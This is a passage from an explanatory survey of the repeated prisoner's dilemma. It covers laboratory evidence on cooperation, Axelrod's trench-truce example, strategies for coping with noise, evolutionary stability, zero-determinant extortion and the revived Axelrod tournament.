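Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when the required probability is 50% or less. With Axelrod's payoffs, this happens once w reaches 0.6, which is above the 0.5 at which cooperation first becomes an equilibrium. In the pooled data, 20% of people cooperated in the first round of the fifteenth match where cooperation was not risk dominant, compared with 63% where it was.

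Even then, the size of S makes a large difference. Cooperation was risk dominant in two treatments with the same w of 0.875. Payoffs here are scaled so that R is 3 and P is 1. With a T of 3.7 and an S of 0.3, 86% of people were opening with cooperation by the seventh match. With a T of 4 and an S of −6, only about a third were. Cooperation became common only where it was worthwhile even for players who were quite pessimistic about their partners.

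Choices alone do not always reveal a person's strategy. Two people using grim trigger who never defect make the same choices as two people who would cooperate whatever happened. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) therefore had people specify plans as well as make choices round by round. A basic plan consisted of a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Some people could choose from a wider set of plans. The survey gives results from an earlier version of the study, with 672 participants. On the same scale as before, the strong temptation has a T of about 8.1 and an S of −2.7, and the weak one has a T of 3.2 and an S of −0.1.

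| Temptation | w | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| Weak | 0.75 | 12% | 35% | 30% |
| Strong | 0.5 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| Strong | 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| Strong | 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% |

Under the strong temptation, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at w = 0.72 and risk dominant at w = 0.82. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses only the equilibrium threshold, and the share of permanent defectors barely changes. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 makes cooperation risk dominant, and that share falls from 47% to 14%. The trend doesn't continue at w = 0.95, but only 36 people played that treatment.

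No more than 8% of people in any treatment chose to cooperate unconditionally, so most of those willing to cooperate were also prepared to retaliate. Tit for tat was popular even though it isn't subgame perfect. Asking people for a plan may make them more systematic, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found that statistical estimates from people's round-by-round choices matched the strategies they chose fairly well.

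### The quiet trenches

Axelrod used the First World War as an example from outside the laboratory. Drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs, he described how opposing units along quiet stretches of the Western Front avoided killing one another, a practice soldiers called "live and let live". Each side let the other eat in peace, and the guns often fired at the same hour and spot each day so that everyone could take cover. Snipers hit harmless targets to show their skill. One British officer wrote that his men seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one.

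In Axelrod's account, each unit faced a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides were better off holding their fire than shelling each other, but a unit did better still by weakening an enemy who held his fire, since he might attack next month. Trench warfare kept the same units opposite each other for weeks, which made w high and retaliation effective. The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering raids, because a unit could not fake the prisoners and casualties that a raid was supposed to produce.

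The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Methodology as ideology* (2008), argues that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma. A man who fires from a trench exposes himself to danger, so holding fire immediately reduced his risk. This made T lower than R. If firing on a quiet enemy is worth 2 and mutual quiet is worth 3, a soldier has no reason to break the quiet, even with an enemy he will never face again. On the politics site Good Authority, Gelman adds that commanders had to induce their men to shoot, and that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same objection in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

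Gelman's argument is persuasive for an infantryman with a rifle, who had little to gain from killing one more German. It fits the artillery less well, since gunners well behind the lines ran a smaller risk when they fired. The reports of three grenades for one also suggest that soldiers thought the other side needed deterring. But soldiers can deter an enemy in many kinds of conflict, so retaliation alone does not establish that T was higher than R. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, complains more broadly that three decades of simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma had produced practically no successful empirical applications. The laboratory studies avoid Gelman's objection because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Historians have to infer the payoffs in the trenches from what soldiers did and wrote, and Axelrod and Gelman infer different games from much the same behaviour.

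## How retaliators recover from mistakes

In the calculations so far, players always make the move they intend and see the other's move correctly. Real dealings contain noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move or misreads the other's move. In September 1983, a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension rose sharply but briefly. Axelrod gives this example in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), the sequel to his book on the tournaments, where he concedes that tit for tat is quite sensitive to noise.

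### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit for tat and Ann defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C 3 | C 3 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 |
| Bob | C 3 | C 3 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 |

The accident sets off alternating defections, as Joss did in the first tournament, so each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If Ann had cooperated in round 3 but Bob had misread her move, the same alternation would have begun one round later.

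Only another accident can end the alternation. In round 9, Ann is due to defect and Bob to cooperate. If Ann cooperates by accident, both cooperate in that round and keep cooperating. If Bob defects by accident, both defect and keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident and restarts the alternation.

When errors are rare, the game therefore consists of long spells of mutual cooperation, mutual defection and alternation. Every second spell is an alternating one, because any accident during the other two kinds leads to it. An accident during alternation is equally likely to restore cooperation or to bring on mutual defection. So the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, and each player averages

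½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

All four outcomes are equally common, so the average payoff is (T + R + P + S)/4, the same as if both players tossed coins. According to a 1985 result by Per Molander, cited in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, this holds for any amount of noise. Fewer errors only slow the decline. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 82% of ten-round matches contain no errors, so errors affect short matches little. A 200-round game has four errors on average.

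### Forgiving at random

Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with a fixed probability, g. Suppose g is 1/3. After Ann's accidental defection in round 3, Bob has a one in three chance of forgiving her, and if he does, both cooperate again in round 4. If he retaliates, Ann has the same chance of forgiving him in round 5. The accident and the retaliation that follows last three rounds on average. The pair earns 5 points instead of 6 in each of those rounds, so it loses about 3 points per accident.

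A larger g would end the echo sooner, but it would also make cheating cheaper. Against plain tit for tat, a single deliberate defection gains 2 points (T − R) and then costs 3 (R − S). Generous tit for tat retaliates only with probability 1 − g, so the expected cost falls to 3(1 − g). If another round is almost certain, the threat deters a single defection as long as

(1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

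At Axelrod's payoffs this limit is 1/3. A player who defects in every round meets cooperation a fraction g of the time and averages P + g(T − P), which is no more than R if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2 here. Generous tit for tat has to deter both kinds of cheat, so the most it can forgive is the smaller of the two limits:

g = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

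The table compares several levels of forgiveness. The second column gives the average payoff for each of two generous players in a long game with 1% errors. The third gives the average payoff for a cheat who defects every other round in a long game without errors. The last gives the continuation probability needed to make cheating unprofitable, also without errors.

| Forgiveness (g) | Pair's average with errors | Cheat's average | w needed |
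|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 2.95 | 2.80 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3.25 | none is enough |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the points lost to noise. Forgiving one in three adds only another 0.06 points a round, and it raises the cheat's average to the full 3. With 10% errors, the same increase in forgiveness helps more, raising the pair's average from 2.52 to 2.74. The figure of one third also applies only if the game practically never ends. At w = 0.9, if a player forgives more than about 26% of defections, an occasional defection raises the defector's score.

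The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at the same figure by simulation in 1992. Each strategy in their population consisted of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player cooperated and one for cooperating after a defection. Successful strategies became more common, as in Axelrod's simulated generations. A small group of strict retaliators was needed to displace the defectors, but more generous players then replaced the retaliators. In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosopher Grim (1996) recounts that the eventual winner forgave a defection one time in three. When Grim put the players on a grid where they met only their neighbours, the best strategy forgave two times in three. The right amount of generosity seems to depend on who meets whom as well as on the payoffs.

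### Accepting punishment

Contrite tit for tat avoids the trade-off by treating its own mistakes differently from the other player's. It plays tit for tat, except that after defecting by mistake it accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn. If Ann defects by accident in round 3, Bob retaliates in round 4 while Ann cooperates. Plain tit for tat would have Ann defect in round 5, but under contrite tit for tat she and Bob both cooperate, so the pair loses only 2 points from the accident.

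A contrite player retaliates against a deliberate cheat just as a plain tit for tat player would, because she doesn't excuse anyone else's defections. Contrition also makes the threat of retaliation more believable. When both players used plain tit for tat at w = 0.9, Bob did better by forgiving Ann than by retaliating. If he knows that Ann will accept her punishment, he can expect 32 points from retaliating and 30 from forgiving.

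However, contrition only works if Ann knows she made a mistake. If she cooperates and Bob misreads her move, she sees an unprovoked defection in the next round and retaliates. Bob thinks his own defection was justified, so he retaliates too, and neither sees any reason to be contrite. Contrition also doesn't fix the other player's mistakes if that player uses plain tit for tat. Generosity is cruder, but it works no matter who made the mistake or whether anyone noticed it.

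### Changing course after a bad result

Win-stay, lose-shift ignores who was at fault. It repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after P or S. Ann's accidental defection in round 3 earns her T, so she defects again in round 4. Bob earned S, so he switches to defection. Both then get P and switch back to cooperation in round 5. The repair is quick and certain, and it also works for misread moves, but the round of mutual defection raises the pair's total loss to 5 points.

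The same rule leads win-stay, lose-shift to exploit unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against one, it earns 5, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting until another accident occurs. It does badly against a constant defector. Both 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting count as losses, so it switches every round and averages half a point, while the defector averages 3.

Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to constant defectors. A constant defector averages (T + P)/2 per round against it, so a population of win-stay, lose-shift players can hold out only if 2R exceeds T + P. With Axelrod's payoffs, 2R and T + P both equal 6, so defectors and cooperators each average 3. Even this tie assumes an endless game. At w = 0.9, a constant defector expects about 31 points from a match against win-stay, lose-shift, compared with 30 for cooperating. A slightly less trusting version,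 which cooperates after mutual defection only 90% of the time, lowers a constant defector's long-run average to about 2.9 but takes longer to recover from accidents.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, simulated competition among strategies defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and kept introducing new strategies by mutation. Win-stay, lose-shift, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful, probably in part because it exploits unconditional cooperators. Among generous tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators can spread because everyone is cooperating anyway, and defectors can then exploit them. They have much more trouble spreading among win-stay, lose-shift players, who start exploiting them after the first accidental defection.

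Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had already described the strategy in a 1965 book and named it Simpleton because of its many shortcomings. Rapoport later submitted tit for tat to Axelrod's tournaments.

### Axelrod's programs with added errors

Axelrod admits the 1993 result made him a little protective of tit for tat. He and Jianzhong Wu, a visiting game theorist from Beijing, reprogrammed all 63 rules from his second tournament, added random errors and entered the new strategies alongside the old. They also used simulated generations and theoretical analysis.

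In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit for tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

The way each strategy handles mistakes suggests why. Axelrod's entrants had written their programs for a game without errors, so many of the programs would echo a mistake indefinitely. A generous player can stop such an echo whoever started it, whereas a contrite player can stop only those that follow its own mistakes. Once both players can correct their own mistakes, generosity is less useful but still carries the risk of exploitation.

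The results of the two studies conflict on win-stay, lose-shift, but the strategy faced very different opponents in each. Nowak and Sigmund's strategies used only the previous round. Axelrod's field included programs with much longer memories, some designed to find and exploit weaknesses. There is no particular reason to think either field represents the opponents that people or animals meet. Researchers who revived the second tournament in 2025 also ran noisy versions of it.

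### How people play when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber observed 384 people playing the repeated game with noise at Harvard. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. After each round, the match continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer flipped one move in eight, and players learned when it had flipped their own move but not their partner's. Each person played around ten matches, always with a new partner, and the results come from the last four.

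When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, permanent defection was the sole equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. With the larger benefits they cooperated in 49% to 61%. To see what noise itself did, the experimenters varied the error rate at the largest benefit:

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after punishing |
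|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more patient with a first defection when it might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. They were also more willing to make peace after punishing someone. Oddly, they were most patient at the lower error rate, and the experimenters had no explanation.

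The experimenters also estimated which strategies people were using. When cooperation brought the largest benefit and one move in eight went wrong, only 7% seemed to play tit for tat, while 20% played tit for two tats. In total, 63% used strategies that did not retaliate after a first defection. Most of this patience came from looking back over several rounds rather than from forgiving at random, as generous tit for tat does. A second defection in a row is much less likely to be an accident, so waiting for one is a sensible way to tell deliberate defections from mistakes.

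Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even in the treatment where it was an equilibrium. Evolutionary models, including the one in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007), had predicted that people would adopt it there. Against the people in that treatment, it would have earned about 15% less than tit for two tats. Constant defection would have earned 29% less, yet 23% of people seemed to choose it. People who almost never cooperate have little chance to learn that cooperating would earn them more.

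Patient players might have been kinder, so the experimenters also had everyone divide some money with a stranger at the end. People who gave more were no more likely to overlook a first defection, which suggests the patience was mostly strategic. The matches averaged only about eight rounds, too short to distinguish a player who never forgives from one who punishes for a long time. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study, from 2016, as successful. It counts a replication as successful if the effect is statistically significant and in the original direction, so a success is only weak evidence about the estimated share of each strategy.

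Patience left people open to exploitation. Tit for two tats was not an equilibrium in any treatment, because a player can exploit it by defecting every other round. In the treatment with the largest benefit, the best strategy the experimenters simulated was to defect in the first round, hoping the partner would blame an accident, and then play tit for two tats. But it would have earned only 0.2% more than playing tit for two tats from the start, and nobody seems to have tried it. When cooperation gave the partner 4 points instead of 8, the best strategy of this kind would have earned several per cent more. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found the same tension in simulations. The strategies that coped best with errors were generally the most forgiving, but forgiveness made them easier to exploit. Raising the rewards of cooperation made it easier to find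 strategies that resisted exploitation.

At a 1988 conference of American and Soviet specialists, one player did exploit an opponent's patience in front of an audience. Axelrod had asked Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet nuclear strategist, to play nine rounds against Catherine Kelleher, an American security expert who had worked in the White House. Each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong. Kelleher defected six times, and Blagovolin assumed that most of these defections were accidents. He told Axelrod that he had expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. Kelleher had guessed that he would think so, and five of her six defections were deliberate. She finished with 25 points and he with 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had played contrite tit for tat, with the same accidents, she would have scored 27 and he 22.

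## Whether a retaliating population can be invaded or exploited

A population of retaliators may also meet strategies that nobody submitted to Axelrod's tournaments, including some that appear harmless.

### Drift

At w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players can expect 30 points each from a match. An always-cooperator matched with tit for tat can also expect 30, because neither ever defects. Natural selection therefore favors neither strategy, and the share of always-cooperators rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

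Drift matters because a defector earns 14 points from tit for tat but 50 from an always-cooperator. If always-cooperators make up a share c of the population, a rare defector averages 14 + 36c. Defectors spread when this exceeds the 30 points that the other players earn from each other, which happens once c passes 4/9, or about 44%. Below that share, they die out.

If enough tit-for-tat players are left by then, cooperation recovers, as it did in the earlier simulation with three strategies. If drift has almost eliminated them, the defectors take over.

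Whether this makes tit for tat unstable depends on the definition of stability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares several. Axelrod's requires only that no newcomer earn more against the natives than the natives earn against one another. Tit for tat meets this condition whenever w is at least 2/3, because ties are allowed. Maynard Smith's adds that if the newcomer earns exactly as much against the natives as they earn against one another, it must earn less against its own kind than the natives earn against it. Tit for tat fails this condition because it earns 30 against always-cooperators, the same as they earn against one another.

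### Two newcomers at once

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that this weakness is unavoidable. Their example uses tit for two tats and suspicious tit for tat, which is tit for tat with a defection in the first round. These are the expected scores of the row player at w = 0.9:

| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
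|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

Tit for tat retaliates against the suspicious player's opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting. Tit for two tats does not retaliate, so it and the suspicious player cooperate from the second round on. If mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, tit for two tats therefore does better than tit for tat and spreads without relying on chance. The suspicious players decline at first, but once tit for two tats makes up about 65% of the population, they too earn more than tit for tat.

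The general argument covers any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. When two natives play each other, they produce the same sequence of moves every time, so they never use most of their rule. A newcomer can follow the same sequence but react differently to one unexpected move. A second newcomer makes that move, then cooperates for ever with anyone who reacts in the new way and defects for ever against anyone who reacts as the natives do. The first newcomer scores higher than the natives against the second newcomer and the same as them in every other match.

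This kind of invasion works if the invader gains more from the reward than it loses through the new reaction. With Axelrod's payoffs, it need lose no more than 1 point, by cooperating once with a defector. It then earns 3 points instead of 1 in every later round, so an average of half a later round makes up the loss, and the invasion pays off if w, the probability of another round, is above 1/3. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the field (Brembs 1996), gives the general condition as w > min[(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)], which also comes to 1/3 here. Any game long enough for tit for tat to deter cheats is therefore long enough for this kind of invasion. Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that randomise in 1994.

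The proof depends on players never making mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors eventually produce every sequence, so a variant that reacts differently no longer earns the same payoff as the established strategy.

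Contrite tit for tat shows how this can stop drift. After a contrite partner defects by accident, a contrite player retaliates and earns 5, while an always-cooperator keeps cooperating and earns 3, falling 2 points behind with each accident. But permanent defection is also the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves, so errors can stabilise defection just as well.

### Cycles

Boyd and Lorberbaum's result does not cover what happens to a population after newcomers start to displace the natives. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, describe the usual route as an indirect invasion, in which a neutral newcomer spreads by drift and allows a second strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. For example, always-cooperators can drift into a population playing tit for tat, which then lets defectors invade. In an earlier paper,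 *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), they proved that such a path leads out of every equilibrium when w is high enough.

A population of defectors can also return to cooperation. Suspicious tit for tat never cooperates with a permanent defector, so among defectors it earns the same 10 points a match as they do and can spread by chance. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then starts copying can follow. It earns only about 8 points against a defector but 27 against a suspicious player, who copies its first cooperative move. At w = 0.9 it outscores the defectors once about 10% of the population is suspicious. In these two examples, cooperation needs much less luck to invade than defection does.

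García and van Veelen looked for these cycles in simulations that put no limit on how complicated a strategy could be. They represented each strategy as a machine with internal states, each of which specified a move and which state came next. A mutation could add or delete a state, or change a move or a transition. In one run with 512 players, w = 0.75 and T = 4 (a slightly lower temptation payoff than Axelrod's), the average payoff repeatedly rose towards the level of mutual cooperation and fell back towards that of mutual defection.

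García and van Veelen mention a 1993 study by Fogel in which cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but most of its runs lasted only 200 generations, too few to show whether cooperation would later collapse. They conclude that making players cleverer would do little to stop the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutations arise.

Mutation can protect cooperation. If it keeps 2% of a population defecting, tit for tat earns about 0.18 points more per match than an always-cooperator, since it loses less to the defectors. The advantage is tiny on a score of nearly 30, but it always favours tit for tat, and in a large population it can outweigh chance. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that mutation promotes cooperation in the infinitely repeated game. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in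 social dilemmas* (2026), cooperation was generally stable, and mutations made it more robust against neutral newcomers. The simulated mutations favoured strategies with some cooperation probabilities at exactly 0 or 1, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other kinds of mutation.

### How large a share retaliators need

Even if no strategy is perfectly stable, some can resist invasion with a smaller share of the population than others. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) proved that conditional cooperators who retaliate need the smallest share and permanent defectors the largest. They concluded that part of Axelrod's evolutionary story was false, but that he was right that retaliation has an advantage.

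The share of the population that tit for tat needs depends on the invader. Against permanent defectors in a population that mixes at random, it needs only 1/17, or about 6%, at w = 0.9. A harder opponent is a club whose members defect in the first round as a signal, then cooperate with anyone who did the same and defect forever against everyone else. Club members earn 28 points from one another and 14 from tit for tat, while tit for tat earns 9 from club members.

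| Natives | Invaders | Share the natives need at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Permanent defectors | 6% |
| Tit for tat | The club | 54% |
| Permanent defectors | Tit for tat | 94% |

As w approaches 1, the 54% falls towards one half and the 94% rises towards 100%. Tit for tat can therefore resist these invaders with a little over half the population, while permanent defectors need almost all of it. Bendor and Swistak's theorems also cover other games with a conflict between cooperation and self-interest. The theorems don't rule out drift, because a population can count as stable under their definition even if a neutral newcomer stays.

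### Forcing a relation between two scores

The invaders described so far relied on ties or on help from other newcomers. A player might also try to exploit a single retaliator directly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a simple way for one player to control how its score relates to its opponent's.

Suppose Ann remembers only the previous round. She cooperates with probability p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only she did, p₃ after only Bob did, and p₄ after neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds with these four outcomes over a very long game.

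Ann cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Every round except the first follows another round, so this share must also equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

This holds whatever Bob does, and Ann chooses all four coefficients. Her average score is 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄, and Bob's is 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄. If she builds her coefficients from a combination of these payoffs, the same combination of the two average scores equals zero. Press and Dyson derived this by setting a determinant to zero, so such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies.

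An extortioner uses this to claim a fixed multiple of the other player's surplus, the amount by which a score exceeds P. Suppose Ann wants three times Bob's surplus. For each outcome she takes her own payoff minus 1, subtracts three times Bob's payoff minus 1, and divides by 26 to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. (Any divisor of at least 13 would work.)

| Last round | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus | Ann's minus 3 × Bob's | Ann cooperates with probability |
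|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob always cooperates, Ann ends up cooperating in 7/11 of the rounds. Bob earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Ann earns 3 when she cooperates and 5 when she defects, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is about 2.73, exactly three times Bob's surplus of about 0.91.

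If Bob instead cooperates at random half the time, he gets about 1.52 and Ann 2.56. If he never cooperates, both get 1. Bob gains by cooperating more, but Ann gains three times as much. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory doesn't help him, because any strategy that uses it has the same effect as one with a memory as short as Ann's.

Tit for tat is a zero-determinant strategy that doesn't extort. Its factor is 1, so it forces both players to have equal average scores in a long game. An extortioner with a factor of 3 forces its own surplus, the amount it averages above 1 point a round, to be three times its opponent's. When the two strategies meet, both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero. The extortioner therefore averages 1 point a round, while retaliators average 3 with one another.

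Another version fixes the opponent's score. By cooperating with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, Ann holds Bob to an average of exactly 2 however he plays. She can choose any score for him between P and R, but she cannot fix her own.

The title of Press and Dyson's paper refers to opponents who keep adjusting their play to raise their own score. In their simulations, such an opponent always ended up cooperating fully with an extortioner, although they did not prove that this must happen. If Bob realises that Ann can change her strategy, he can instead refuse to cooperate until she asks for less. Press and Dyson compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. But if Ann has fixed her strategy and won't revise it, refusing only lowers Bob's score.

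### Why generosity spreads further

An extortioner who succeeds will have imitators or offspring, and eventually they will meet one another. Two extortioners with a factor of 3 would each need three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both earn P. Once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again.

Among always-cooperators, a rare extortioner earns 3.73 a round against their 3, so extortioners spread. When extortioners are common, they earn about 1 a round, while a rare always-cooperator earns 1.91. The two groups balance when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population, at which point everyone averages only about 2.5. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) showed that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive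 ones, unless they can recognise each other. Those that can are able to exploit outsiders without also suffering from their own kind.

Extortion can still help cooperation get started. An always-cooperator earns nothing from a permanent defector but 1.91 from an extortioner, so cooperators do better among extortioners than among defectors. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations. For instance, a host species could exploit the organisms living inside it, because hosts would never play this game against other hosts.

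Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified generous zero-determinant strategies that do well in evolving populations. Such a player measures scores downwards from R instead of upwards from P, and accepts the larger shortfall. With a factor of 3, one version cooperates with probabilities 1, 13/22, 1/2 and 2/11. These are the long-run averages, with the row player's score first:

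| | Against an always-cooperator | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Extortioner | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A generous player never outscores an opponent. But an extortioner who enters a generous population scores 2.5, while the generous players score 3 with each other. A generous player who enters an extortionate population scores 1.5, while the extortioners score 1 with each other. Generous players can therefore replace extortioners and then keep them out. A permanent defector also scores less against generous players than they score with each other.

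Stewart and Plotkin make an exception for the smallest populations, where one extortioner's effect on the others' scores is large. If one extortioner joins two generous players and everyone plays everyone else, the extortioner averages 2.5 and the generous players average 2.25. With these strategies, the generous players outscore the extortioner only when the population has more than four members.

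Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, describe a broader division between partner and rival strategies. A partner is generous and achieves mutual cooperation, while a rival never lets the other player come out ahead. Partners do well in large populations and rivals in head-to-head matches. Tit for tat is both in a long game without errors, but a few errors stop it from cooperating reliably with a copy of itself.

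Murase and Baek searched for strategies that could be both partners and rivals and found some, including one they call CAPRI. Its five rules are to cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover, and otherwise defect. It did very well in their evolutionary simulations. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) note that no strategy that remembers only one round can combine the two roles, which is probably why earlier studies missed such strategies.

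### People against extortioners

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous opponent to see whether people would give in to extortion. The extortioners outscored every person they faced, but they earned less than the generous players. People facing an extortioner refused to cooperate fully, even though this lowered their own earnings. Extortion makes such a refusal an unusually efficient punishment. With an extortion factor of 3, for example, the extortioner loses three points for every point the other person gives up.

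A later experiment in which people played against computer programs, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), found the opposite. People cooperated as much with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and cooperated more as play went on. The extortionate program scored significantly higher, and in half of the cases it scored more than it would have under mutual cooperation. The paper attributes this to most people gradually giving in over a long game. That would fit both results, since resisting a program that never changes is pointless, and people may need many rounds to learn this.

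Human extortioners can respond when their partners resist, but they don't necessarily back down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some pairs played 49 rounds with a €10 bonus for the player who scored more. Players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners and did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than generous players in a treatment without one.

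*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* found that extortion paid without a bonus when one player had more power than the others. In one treatment, powerful players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of powerful players who did not extort. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort in several kinds of social dilemma, but succeeded only where extortionate strategies were part of a Nash equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

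## Which strategies win against other fields of opponents

Axelrod tested how much tit for tat's win depended on its opponents by giving more weight to some of the programs he already had. Researchers can now play more than two hundred other strategies against one another thousands of times. They have also rerun his second tournament.

### The second tournament, 25,000 times

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost, and so is the program that ran the matches in his second. The entries to the second tournament survive in Fortran, an early programming language. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Vincent Knight and four colleagues got these entries to run on modern computers and connected them to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They kept Axelrod's five game lengths but ran the tournament 25,000 times, where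 he had run it once, to average out the effect of programs that make random choices.

Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. It averaged 2.878 points a round, almost exactly its score in 1980. Otto Borufsen's entry, which originally came third, won 31%, and seven other programs won the rest. With different random numbers, Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but it also has ways of getting out of mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the other player has cooperated and switches to defection if that player seems random or very uncooperative.

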